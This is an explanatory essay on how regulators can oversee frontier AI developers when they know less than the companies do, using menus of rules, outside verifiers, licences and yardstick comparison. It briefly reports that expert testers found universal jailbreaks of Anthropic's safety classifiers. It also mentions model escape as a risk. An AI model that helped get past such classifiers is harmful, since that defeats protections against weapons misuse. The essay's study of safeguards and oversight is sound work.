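# Regulating frontier AI developers through outside verifiers when the regulator knows less than the companies

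## What developers know that a regulator does not

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules governments apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws usually identify these companies by the computing power they use, their revenue or their spending. The rules aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its operators' control. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the main ones: the European Union's AI Act (whose duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a bill in the US Congress.

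Regulators often know less than the companies they oversee, and this problem is older than AI. A regulator that sets electricity prices has to estimate what it costs the utility to produce power, and the utility has good reason to overstate that cost. An AI regulator is in much the same position. It does not know how hard safety is for each company to achieve, what it costs, or how much effort the company has made. One response is to bring in a verifier, meaning any outside body that checks a developer's safety claims or practices, such as an auditor, an evaluator, an insurer or a licensed organisation.

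*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal for frontier regulation on the assumptions that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. Either problem would be manageable alone, because a well-informed regulator could order exactly what it wanted, and a regulator that knew less could ask a company that shared its goals.

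### What stays inside the company

Before a new model launches, only the developer and the people it invites can run it, so only they know what it can do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how open developers are, found that they tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks but say little about their methods. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were among the least open about training data and training compute. Some of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies rather than from growing secrecy.

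A developer also knows which models its own staff use. Outsiders can learn about a released product from user reports, press coverage and rivals' tests, but they have no such sources for a system used only inside the company. Some of these internal systems are "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Kwon and Casper point out that this lack of outside information makes the regulator's problem circular, because the regulator needs information to direct its oversight but can compel that information only through oversight.

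Developers also know more than a regulator about the downsides of their safeguards. A safeguard costs money, uses computing power, can take time, and annoys customers when it blocks harmless requests. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Outsiders now know about the delay, but only Anthropic is well placed to estimate how much it reduced sales or helped competitors.

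Finally, the developer knows how much effort it put into testing the model, including how many people tested it, for how long, and whether they stopped when the results looked good.

### Training compute

Developers do not always report even training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though it seems easy to report and some laws use it to decide which developers they cover. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which covers models up to 2025, notes that the developers of US models have not directly reported it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also withheld parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

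Outsiders have to estimate training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose data Stanford HAI uses, estimates it from the hardware and how long it ran, or by counting operations based on the model's architecture and training data. Where neither is possible, it infers compute from benchmark scores, by comparison with models whose compute is known. This last method could mislead a regulator, because a developer that had found a way to get strong capabilities out of little compute would look like one that had used a lot.

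The disclosures of 2026 are mostly financial and do not cover individual models. Anthropic filed its prospectus for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. The outlet estimated that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Epoch AI puts the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion, again for the whole company. Anthropic redacted the total of its future computing commitments in the public filing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites two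 press estimates, at least $518 billion and up to $807 billion, and warns that they were calculated on different bases.

Dividing such totals by the number of models does not give the cost of any one model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compared the research spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed in their listing documents with estimates for the models they released, and found that most of the money had not gone to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5 took a smaller final run than its predecessor but probably more compute in total once experiments are counted. A rule based on the final run would therefore have ranked GPT-5 as the smaller undertaking. Even for a company's total compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a median with a 90%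 credible interval, the range it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

A regulator may see more than the public does. The EU's code of practice requires detailed reports on models that go on the market. But Kwon and Casper note that California's and New York's laws require confidential summaries of risk from internal use rather than the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law provides for independent verification.

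### The price of one safeguard

Anthropic has been unusually open about what its safeguards cost, so outsiders can track how the cost of one of them has changed. This safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that monitor conversations and block those in which a user seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are meant to stop "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safety training.

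In January 2025 Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's researchers then found attacks that got around this version, and their first remedy made the bill worse. They replaced the separate checks on the user's input and the model's output with one classifier that reads both together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, put that design at about 50% more than the earlier safeguard. (The company's own summary speaks of "a 50% increase in compute", which a reader could easily take for half the cost of running the model.)

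Later versions needed less compute. A classifier that takes little compute now screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier. The first stage reuses calculations that the guarded model has already made. Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes one-fortieth of the compute of the single combined classifier, with 0.05% of traffic flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra compute at roughly 1%. The figures, which are Anthropic's own, are consistent, since 23.7% times 1.5, divided by 40, is about 0.9%. The comparison is inexact because the 1% refers to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier would add a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

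Even with those reservations, the change is large. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in half a year. As an illustration, if the classifiers ran on all of that traffic, an overhead of 23.7% would come to about $560 million and one of 1% to about $24 million. If a regulator had asked in January 2025 what such protection costs, an honest answer would have been more than twenty times too high a year later. An equally honest answer in between, about the combined classifier, would have wrongly suggested that the cost was rising. A developer without Anthropic's methods might still face the higher cost, or might claim that it did.

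### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists divide what a regulator cannot see into two kinds. One is hidden information, which textbooks call adverse selection. It consists of facts about a developer's own costs or risks that the developer knows and the regulator does not. A developer exploits hidden information if it has cut the overhead of its classifiers to 1% but tells the regulator that the overhead is 24%.

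Hidden action, or moral hazard, is effort or conduct that the regulator cannot observe. It is common in safety testing. Anthropic tested an intermediate version of its classifiers in a bounty programme that paid outsiders to break the system. No participant found one jailbreak that drew out answers to all the target questions in about the detail an unguarded model would give. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a field, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Had the company stopped at the bounty, it could have reported a clean result without lying, and a regulator could not have seen from that result that further testing effort was missing.

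Even developers find it hard to measure how much effort their testers put in. Sharma and colleagues had to estimate from usage logs how long their testers had spent testing the first generation of classifiers, and arrived at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

Hidden information and hidden action need different remedies. A regulator can address hidden information by making the company reveal what it already knows, and hidden action by watching the company at work or tying its rewards and penalties to results. In practice, the two problems overlap. The 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's classifiers in January 2025 reflected the technology the company then had, but reducing it took a year of research that the company could have chosen not to do. A developer that says its costs are high may have a hard problem, or it may never have looked for a cheaper solution.

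Developers, like regulators, don't know some of the risks. Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks of frontier systems are poorly understood and change quickly. If so, a developer may sincerely not know what its model can do, and no incentive scheme can get it to disclose information it doesn't have.

### Why one standard for everyone fails

An invented example shows the problem with treating all companies the same when the regulator cannot tell them apart. Let *s* be the level of safety, and let each unit of it be worth $12 million to the public. Reaching level *s* costs a low-cost developer *s*² million dollars and a high-cost developer 3*s*² million. Each expects $50 million in profit from its model before paying for safety.

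A regulator that knew everything would raise each company's safety level until one more unit of safety cost as much as it was worth, which is 12. At level *s*, an extra unit costs the low-cost developer 2*s* and the high-cost developer 6*s*, so the regulator would set their levels at 6 and 2. The table shows the public value of the safety minus its cost, in millions of dollars.

| Required level | Low-cost developer | High-cost developer | Total |
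|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2, set separately | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 for both | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| 3 for both | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| 6 for both | 36 | stops: cost 108, profit 50 | n/a |

A low standard requires too little of the company that could do more, while a high one drives the other company out of business. Level 3 is the best single standard, but it still loses a quarter of the gain and is too lax for one developer and too strict for the other.

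Some people will answer that a developer that cannot afford to keep its model from helping to start a pandemic should be driven out, not held to a weaker standard. That is a fair reply, and the example avoids it only by assuming that the high-cost developer's model is worth having at level 2. A common floor is easy to defend where the harm is catastrophic. The remaining problem with a uniform rule is that it does not require companies to do more than the floor, even when they could do so cheaply.

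Setting levels separately requires knowing which developers have high costs, and the regulator cannot rely on them to report this truthfully. Suppose it refunded each company's costs, in cash or in lighter duties elsewhere. A high-cost developer would receive 12 for reaching level 2. A low-cost developer that claimed to have high costs would also receive 12, but the work would cost it only 4, so it would keep 8. A developer's information rent is the gain it keeps because it could pass itself off as one for whom safety is more expensive. The derivation of how large that rent has to be, and how a regulator can shrink it, belongs with the proposal to offer developers a choice of rules.

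### Who checks, when, and against what

A regulator that relies on a verifier sees the developer mostly through the verifier's report. The report helps only to the extent that the verifier is competent and candid. The regulator doesn't know how thoroughly the verifier examined the developer, which is another case of hidden action, or what the verifier found but left out. If the developer pays the verifier's fees, the verifier may have reasons to be less thorough. The regulator now has two parties it cannot observe directly, and it hopes the verifier will be easier to supervise than the developer.

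Ex-ante verification means checking a model before it is released or used. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and to drug companies, which submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing. Ex-post measures, such as lawsuits, fines, and reporting duties, apply after an incident or harm. California's law allows 15 days for incident reports, and New York's allows 72 hours. With ex-post measures, the regulator does not need to know what safety costs, because a company that expects to pay for damage will weigh that cost itself. These measures work badly for harms that are irreversible or whose damages exceed the company's assets.

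Frontier developers also write the rules they are checked against. These rules, known as frontier AI frameworks, set out how a developer will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A compliance audit establishes only whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass every one. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework, if followed, reduces risk enough. If a framework requires 1,000 hours of attack testing, an auditor can confirm the hours from records, but judging whether 1,000 hours is enough for this model is much harder. Compliance audits mostly address hidden action, while assessing adequacy requires hidden information about what the model can do and what better protection would cost. Schuett and colleagues nonetheless assume that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules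 in advance, and they want regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely while the state builds its own expertise.

There are six competing proposals for regulating under these conditions. The first would offer developers a menu of regulatory options, designed so that each kind of company picks the one meant for it. The second, yardstick comparison, would set a company's target from the results of similar companies. The third would have governments license private verifiers, called independent verification organisations in recent US laws and bills. The fourth would audit the whole company in depth, with access to its staff and internal records. The fifth would require developers to carry insurance, so that insurers check what they are covering. The sixth would have the state examine developers itself. Supporters of these proposals disagree about whether a verifier will report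 its findings truthfully, how much anyone can establish before a model is released, and whether penalties are large enough to make honesty the better choice.

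## The case for offering developers a choice of rules

A regulator that cannot trust a company's claims about its costs can offer the company a menu of regulatory options and learn something from which one it chooses. Economists worked out this method in the 1980s with monopolies such as utilities in mind.

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) considers a company that reports its own cost to a regulator. The regulator announces in advance the price and subsidy that will follow each possible report. It chooses them to maximise a weighted sum of consumers' gains and the company's profit, subject to two constraints. The company must not lose money, because then it would refuse to operate (the participation constraint), and it must not be able to gain by misreporting its cost (the incentive constraint).

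The regulator loses nothing by insisting on truthful reports. If companies would lie in a predictable way under some other scheme, the regulator could work out what each company would get by lying and promise it the same for telling the truth. But it does have to pay companies to tell the truth. *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory* (Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues, 1987) calls the regulated company an "informational monopoly" because it earns a profit from what it alone knows.

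Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, give a version with only two possible costs. The low-cost company sells at cost and receives a payment that leaves it a profit. The high-cost company makes no profit, and its price is its cost plus (1 − α) × φ/(1 − φ) × Δ. Here Δ is the gap between the two costs, φ is the probability that the company has low costs, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much the regulator values a dollar of company profit relative to a dollar for consumers. The regulator sets this price above cost to reduce how much the high-cost company sells, and so how much a low-cost company could gain by pretending to have high costs.

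### A menu for two developers

The same reasoning applies to safety. The figures in this example are new, chosen for easy algebra, and all amounts are in millions of dollars. Suppose each unit of safety is worth 10 to the public and reaching level *s* costs a developer θ*s*²/2, where θ is 1 for a low-cost developer and 2 for a high-cost one. The regulator thinks the two kinds are equally likely. It pays the developer a sum *t* and wants to maximize 10*s* − *t*.

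An extra unit costs θ*s* and is worth 10, so a regulator that knew θ would set the levels at 10 for the low-cost developer and 5 for the high-cost one. It would pay each exactly its cost, 50 and 25, and net 50 from the low-cost developer and 25 from the high-cost one, or 37.5 on average.

Suppose only the developer knows θ. A low-cost developer can claim high costs, collect 25 and deliver level 5 at a cost of 12.5. It keeps the other 12.5, which is its information rent. To get level 10 from this developer, the regulator must make honesty equally profitable, which means paying 62.5 instead of 50. The regulator's average net benefit falls to 31.25.

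The regulator can do better by changing the levels. Call the option meant for the low-cost developer demanding and the one meant for the high-cost developer modest, and let *s* now be the level in the modest option. The high-cost developer participates only if the payment covers its cost, which is *s*². A low-cost developer that took the same payment would spend only *s*²/2 and keep *s*²/2, so the demanding option has to leave it at least that much profit. The regulator therefore nets 50 − *s*²/2 from a low-cost developer and 10*s* − *s*² from a high-cost one. If the two types are equally likely, it maximises the sum, 50 + 10*s* − 1.5*s*², which is largest when *s* = 10/3.

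| | Regulator knows θ | θ private, same levels | θ private, best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding option | level 10 for 50 | level 10 for 62.5 | level 10 for 55.56 |
| Modest option | level 5 for 25 | level 5 for 25 | level 3.33 for 11.11 |
| Low-cost developer's rent | 0 | 12.5 | 5.56 |
| Regulator's average net | 37.5 | 31.25 | 33.33 |

The high-cost developer avoids the demanding option without any policing, because level 10 would cost it 100. The menu also beats a uniform rule, because the best single offer to both developers, level 5 for a payment of 25, nets only 25.

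Lowering the modest level helps because the last units of safety at level 5 are worth barely more than they cost. Moving from level 5 to 4 reduces the regulator's net benefit from a high-cost developer by 1, but it cuts the rent from 12.5 to 8.

If the regulator did not care who got the money, it could pay every developer 10 per unit of safety and let each choose its own level. The developers would choose the efficient safety levels, 10 and 5, and keep the whole gain. Armstrong and Sappington make the same point about monopolists. The regulator sets the modest option below the efficient level only to save itself money.

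The best menu therefore leaves the developer that struggles most with safety at level 3.33, even though level 5 would be worth its cost. A legal floor of 4 would partly correct this and leave the regulator with a net benefit of 33. A floor of 5 would correct it fully and leave the regulator with 31.25, only about 2 less than with no floor.

The information problem can also disappear by itself. Armstrong and Sappington describe companies whose fixed costs are high when their running costs are low. Such a company has a reason to exaggerate its running costs, but doing so would also understate its fixed costs, which gives it a reason not to. Something similar might hold for a developer that maintains a large safety team and can therefore add safeguards cheaply. In the example, if the low-cost developer had extra fixed costs between 12.5 and 50, the regulator could cover them, require levels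 10 and 5, and pay no rent. Below 12.5, the low-cost developer would still gain by claiming high running costs, and above 50, the high-cost developer would claim to have the expensive team.

### Fixed-price and cost-plus contracts

In Baron and Myerson's model, a company cannot change its costs. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) lets the company reduce them through effort. The regulator sees the final cost but not how hard the company worked to reduce it, so the regulator faces both hidden information and hidden action.

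A fixed-price contract pays a set sum whatever the company spends. The company keeps every dollar it saves, so it has good reason to economise. But the sum must be large enough to cover a high-cost company's spending, so a low-cost company earns a surplus, or rent. Under a cost-plus contract, the regulator reimburses actual spending, sometimes with a fee on top. Low-cost companies then earn no rent, but no company has a reason to cut costs.

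Suppose a safeguard costs one developer $40 million and another $60 million. Either could cut its cost by $10 million through management effort, which it regards as a $4 million burden that does not appear in its accounts. A single fixed price must be at least $54 million to keep the high-cost developer, and the low-cost developer then gains $20 million. Under cost-plus contracts, the regulator pays $60 million and $40 million, an average of $50 million, and neither developer makes the effort. If the regulator offers a choice between a fixed price of just over $34 million and full reimbursement, the low-cost developer takes the fixed price and makes the effort, while the high-cost developer takes reimbursement. The average payment is then about $47 million, compared with $44 million if the regulator knew everything.

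Laffont and Tirole's optimal menu includes contracts between these extremes, in which the regulator covers part of the cost. The most efficient company gets a fixed price, and the regulator covers more of the costs of less efficient ones. In Armstrong and Sappington's two-company version, the low-cost company operates at its efficient cost, while the high-cost company operates above its own efficient cost.

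The history of Anthropic's classifiers shows why the type of contract matters. If a regulator in January 2025 had offered relief in proportion to the computing power that safeguards used, Anthropic would have earned the most relief when its overhead was 23.7% and lost nearly all of it by cutting the overhead to about 1%. A fixed amount of relief would have rewarded the research that made this cut possible. However, Laffont and Tirole assume that the regulator observes costs accurately, which is doubtful when a company runs safeguards, research and products on one shared pool of computing power. Under cost-plus rules, the company would be tempted to book other work as safety spending.

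### Adding a verifier

Both models rely only on what companies choose. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) also lets the regulator audit companies at a cost. The optimal policy is to audit companies that report high costs and order a refund to consumers if actual costs are lower than the report implied. The regulator has no reason to audit companies that report low costs, because no company gains by understating its costs.

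In the two-developer example, suppose a verifier catches a false claim of high costs with probability *q*, and the regulator then imposes a penalty *F*. A low-cost developer that lies now expects to keep *s*²/2 − *qF*, so the rent needed to keep it honest falls by *qF*. At the original levels the rent was 12.5, so *qF* = 12.5 removes it. This requires a penalty of 50 if the verifier catches a quarter of false claims, or 250 if it catches a twentieth.

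Weaker verification helps too. The table assumes that the regulator adjusts the modest option each time.

| Expected penalty *qF* | Level in the modest option | Low-cost developer's rent | Regulator's average net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 5.56 | 33.33 |
| 5.56 | 3.33 | 0 | 36.11 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| 12.5 | 5 | 0 | 37.5 |

A weak verifier only lowers what the regulator pays, and the modest level stays at 3.33 until the rent is gone. After that, stronger verification also lets the regulator raise the level, which makes the high-cost developer safer. Baron and Besanko find something similar in one important case, where the regulator sets its initial price independently of its auditing decision.

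In the table, going from no verification to enough verification yields a gain of 4.17 per developer. Since only half of the developers claim high costs, the regulator should spend at most 8.33 on checking each such claim. This limit is based only on the saving from exposing false cost claims, and a verifier that discovers a dangerous model may be worth far more.

Mistakes make verification more expensive. If the verifier also penalises honest high-cost developers with probability *e*, only the difference in expected penalties, (*q* − *e*)*F*, deters lying. With *q* at 25% and *e* at 5%, the penalty has to rise from 50 to 62.5. The honest high-cost developer then expects to lose about 3.1 through wrongful penalties, and the regulator has to compensate it by that amount to keep it in the market. When the scheme works, no developer lies, so a regulator cannot judge a verifier by how many false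 claims it exposes.

### What a regulator can offer instead of money

Governments are unlikely to pay some of the world's most valuable companies to be careful. But without payments or some substitute, every developer would pick the lowest level of care on the menu, and the regulator would in effect have a single minimum standard.

Economic research on regulation without payments supports the same conclusion. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, find conditions under which the best policy for Baron and Myerson's monopolist is a simple price cap, sometimes one that drives out higher-cost companies. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, rule out subsidies but keep taxes. Under their policy, the company can choose any low price but pays tax if it sets a high one.

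The regulator can replace most of the payment with permission to operate. Suppose each developer expects a profit of 50 from its model before safety costs, and the regulator can keep the model off the market. The regulator can then subtract 50 from both payments in the best menu without changing any developer's choice. The demanding option then carries a benefit of 5.56, and the modest option a fee of 38.89. The high-cost developer breaks even, and the low-cost one still keeps its rent of 5.56. So an AI regulator needs a fairly small reward for developers that accept strict duties, a substantial charge for those that choose lighter ones, and a credible threat to refuse permission.

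The reward could be faster clearance of new models, lighter reporting or protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom discuss a plan of the last kind in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. Their plan, introduced in California as SB 813, would give liability protection to developers that comply with a private certifier's standards.

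The regulator knows what a dollar is worth to a company, but not what a reward such as a month's head start is worth. If the regulator replaces the payments in the earlier version with concessions, and the low-cost developer values them at half what the regulator assumes, the demanding option is worth 27.8 to the developer and costs it 50. The modest option is worth 5.56 and costs 5.56, so the developer either takes that option or leaves the market. The regulator now also has to guess how much companies value the concessions, and if it guesses wrong, companies choose the wrong options.

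Concessions can also reduce safety directly. With lighter reporting, the regulator learns less about the developer, which matters if the developer's costs or conduct change later. Liability protection makes a developer less careful about anything the certifier does not check. Faster clearance leaves less time for testing. It also has value only where developers must wait for clearance, which California's and New York's laws don't require.

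Another difficulty is that the regulator may change the terms after a year, once it has learned about developers' costs. A low-cost developer that takes the demanding option earns 5.56 in the first year and nothing in the second, because the regulator now knows its costs and pays exactly 50 to cover them. If it takes the modest option instead, it also earns 5.56 in the first year, but the regulator then believes its costs are high and offers 25 for level 5, which earns the developer 12.5 in the second. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a company's reluctance to do well today because the regulator will set a harder target tomorrow. Armstrong and Sappington note that a regulator unable to commit itself may do better to offer everyone the same terms and not learn their costs. Since AI laws change quickly, developers have good reason to doubt that today's menu will last.

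### Fryer's two tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer applies this reasoning to AI. He criticizes governments for writing detailed rules for an industry whose costs and daily conduct they cannot observe. He also says that companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that were better than people at choosing on merit, because the legal risk was not worth it. This is testimony about hiring software rather than evidence about frontier models, but it illustrates how a uniform rule can drive out products worth keeping.

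Fryer would offer companies two tracks. On Track A, a company accepts full transparency to a certified auditor in exchange for lighter compliance duties. On Track B, it discloses nothing but faces strict liability: it pays for any harm it causes, whether or not it was negligent, with penalties set to match the full harm to society. An audit does little damage to a safe company but could ruin one with something to hide, so the safe company should choose Track A and the risky company Track B. The regulator can then use their choices to tell which companies are risky.

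Whether companies sort themselves this way depends on how much each track costs them. Suppose a safe company expects to cause $5 million of damage and a risky one $40 million. The safe company chooses Track A only if the audit costs it less than the $5 million it expects to pay under Track B's strict liability. If the audit costs $8 million, both companies choose Track B and the regulator learns nothing. If it costs $3 million, the safe company chooses Track A, and the risky one chooses Track B only if it expects the auditor's findings to cost it more than another $37 million.

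Very large harms are a bigger problem for this design. Suppose a developer owns $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer cannot pay more than it owns, so it expects to pay only $20 million. Track B is therefore ten times too cheap for this developer, and no one inspects companies on Track B. For catastrophic risks, Fryer's design would need to close Track B to companies that could not pay for the harm they might cause, or require them to hold enough money or insurance to cover it.

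Both tracks also depend on a developer knowing whether it is safe. A developer that misjudges its own safety will choose the wrong track even when it acts in good faith.

### Which requirements test results can enforce

The argument so far assumes that the regulator can check what level of safety a developer delivers. In practice it may see only how a model answers a limited number of test questions, and on a short test a bad model can pass or a good one fail by chance. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator in this position can keep out every violator without excluding companies that comply.

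In this scheme, the regulator charges companies a fee to enter the market and offers them a menu of licences. Each licence sets how much a company can earn, up to some maximum, depending on its test results. The scheme succeeds if every company that complies with the requirement can expect a profit under at least one licence, and companies that violate it stay out because they can't expect to earn back the fee under any licence.

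Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only when the patterns of test results that count as violations form a credal set, which is closed and convex. Convexity means that any random mixture of two violating patterns also counts as a violation. Closedness is a technical condition about boundary cases.

Many sensible requirements fail this condition. Suppose a model must refuse more than 65% of dangerous biology requests and more than 65% of dangerous hacking requests. One model refuses all the biology requests but only 40% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse. Both violate the rule. A developer that sends each request to one of them at random refuses 70% of both kinds and passes. Its test results match those of an honest developer whose single model refuses 70% of each, so a regulator that bases licences on those results cannot tell the two developers apart.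 The mixture may also be more dangerous, because an attacker who repeats a request will soon reach the model that answers it.

The regulator can close this loophole by treating every mixture of violators as a violator. The two refusal rates would then have to add up to more than 165%, so a developer with equal rates would need over 82.5% on each, and the honest developer at 70% would be excluded. Alternatively, the regulator could require an average above 65%. That rule is enforceable, but it admits the model that refuses only 40% of hacking requests. Checklists are common in regulation, and Singh and colleagues warn that they have this problem in general, since failing any single item is a violation and the combined set of violations is usually not convex.

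If the requirement does meet the condition, the regulator can build licences from ordinary statistical tests. The test assumes the company is a violator until the evidence shows otherwise. It must let violators pass no more often than the fee divided by the maximum earnings. In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, the fee is 15 and the maximum is 250, so the limit is 6%. A violator then expects to earn at most 6% of 250, which equals the fee. Frontier developers have far more to gain. With a fee of $10 million and a market worth $5 billion, violators could be allowed to pass only 0.2% of the time. To show at that standard that a model fails fewer than one request in a thousand, a developer would need about 6,200 independent tests with no failures.

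Another kind of licence lets the company bet on its own model. Suppose the required pass rate is above 90%. The licence starts at the value of the fee, grows by 10% with each test the model passes and loses 90% with each test it fails. If the model's true pass rate is exactly 90%, the licence's expected value stays constant. At 95%, the expected value grows by 5% per test and, ignoring the cap on earnings, exceeds eleven times the fee after 50 tests. At 85%, it shrinks to about 8% of the fee over the same number of tests. The company chooses how much to stake on each test, so one that knows its model is good can profit from the bet.

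Singh and colleagues tested the theory on small problems. In a simulation with three prohibited patterns of results, a provider mixed all three equally. A regulator that compared the mixture with each pattern separately granted the provider a licence, while one that checked against all possible mixtures of the patterns did not. In an image-recognition experiment, one model had learned to identify water birds largely by the water behind them, and a second relied on the water less. The second model's licence grew to the maximum of 250, while the first never earned back the fee of 15.

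None of this work tests a frontier model, and the guarantee covers only incentives. An entry fee may not deter a developer that releases a model for reasons other than expected revenue, such as keeping up with a rival. The proof also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

### When the regulator does not know the odds

The best menu for two developers depended on low and high costs being equally likely. An AI regulator might struggle to estimate such odds, because there are only a few frontier developers and, as the classifiers showed, the cost of a safeguard can fall by more than 90% in a year.

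The best modest level depends heavily on the odds that a developer has low costs. It is 3.33 if the regulator thinks the odds are even, 0.91 if it thinks nine developers in ten have low costs, and 4.74 if it thinks one in ten does. A regulator that assumed nine in ten when the odds were really even would net 28.9, less than the 31.25 it would get by leaving the levels at 10 and 5. To keep those levels, the regulator has to know the two possible costs but not the odds. Keeping them also guarantees it a net of at least 25 with either kind of developer, more than any other modest level guarantees.

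Economists call a policy robust if it performs acceptably even when the regulator's assumptions are wrong. Guo and Shmaya look for a robust policy for regulating a monopolist that understands its industry much better than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a technology whose dangers even the developer discovers only by developing it. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything.

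Under their best policy, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, faces no further charge as it develops the technology, and must stop at a hard limit. No other policy they consider guarantees the regulator a better result under the worst possible course of learning. In AI, the limit might apply to model size, measured by the computing operations used in training. Legal or administrative barriers could replace the fee.

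Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence. If a developer finds something bad enough to make it stop, the regulator would want it to stop too, so there is no reason to distort that decision with extra charges. The hard limit is for moderately good news, when the developer would continue but the regulator would want it to stop. Suppose each further step brings everyone a gain of 1 if the technology is safe, but if it is harmful, the developer loses 1 and the public loses 9. The developer continues whenever it thinks the technology is more than 50% likely to be safe, while the regulator would require more than 90%. At 75%, the developer continues, and the public's expected loss is 1.5 per step.

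A tax that rises steadily with development does not solve this. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing at first, and each later stage without a disaster makes it just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then be unlimited. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because a long period without an accident looks like evidence of safety.

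Under the hard limit, a developer with strong evidence of safety must stop at the same point as one with weak evidence, even though it and the regulator would both gain if it went on. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that offering developers a choice of contracts does not improve the guarantee, so their answer to the critic also weakens the case for menus. A menu gets more safety for the money if the regulator has a fair idea of what safety costs different developers, but a single fee and a single limit protect the regulator just as well if it knows almost nothing about what developers will learn. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also reject a simple tax and prefer a policy that lets the regulator require limited testing before full release.

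Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a regulator that learns over time. They find that it should adjust the limit as its own view of the risk changes, not in response to the developer's stated confidence. How well this works depends on how much expertise the regulator has.

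## The case for judging developers against one another

To design a menu, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of what safety costs different developers. Yardstick comparison gets that information from the industry by setting each company's target from the results of similar companies. If three developers have reached the same level of safety, how much two of them spent is evidence of how much the third needed to spend.

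Andrei Shleifer set out the standard version in 1985. He imagined identical monopolies serving separate regions, under a regulator that sees what each company spends but not how far each could cut its costs. The regulator first collects every company's costs. It then grants each company an allowance equal to the average cost of the others, leaving out that company's own figure. The company keeps whatever remains of the allowance after paying its own costs, and covers any shortfall itself. (Shleifer's full model has two such averages. The other companies' unit costs set the price a company may charge, and their spending on cost reduction sets a lump-sum payment.)

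A company's own spending and reports don't affect its allowance, so it keeps every dollar it saves and gains nothing by exaggerating its costs. All the companies cut their costs until further cuts are not worth the effort, and the averages fall as a result. If the companies are identical, each ends up with an allowance that just covers an efficient company's costs. The regulator pays no information rent and doesn't need to know in advance what an efficient company would spend.

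### Three developers and one expensive outlier

Suppose developers A, B and C spend $10 million, $14 million and $30 million to reach the same safety level. The regulator could pay the allowances in cash or deduct them from a charge for permission to operate, as with a menu.

| Developer | Cost | Allowance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | (14 + 30) / 2 = 22 | +12 |
| B | 14 | (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 | +6 |
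| C | 30 | (10 + 14) / 2 = 12 | −18 |

The allowances add up to 54, which is what the three developers spent, so refunding everyone's spending would have cost the same. But refunds would give C no reason to spend less. Under the yardstick, if C cuts its cost to 20, its allowance stays at 12 and its loss shrinks from 18 to 8. The allowances of A and B fall to 17 and 15. If A instead claims to have spent 16, its own allowance stays at 22, and those of B and C each rise by 3.

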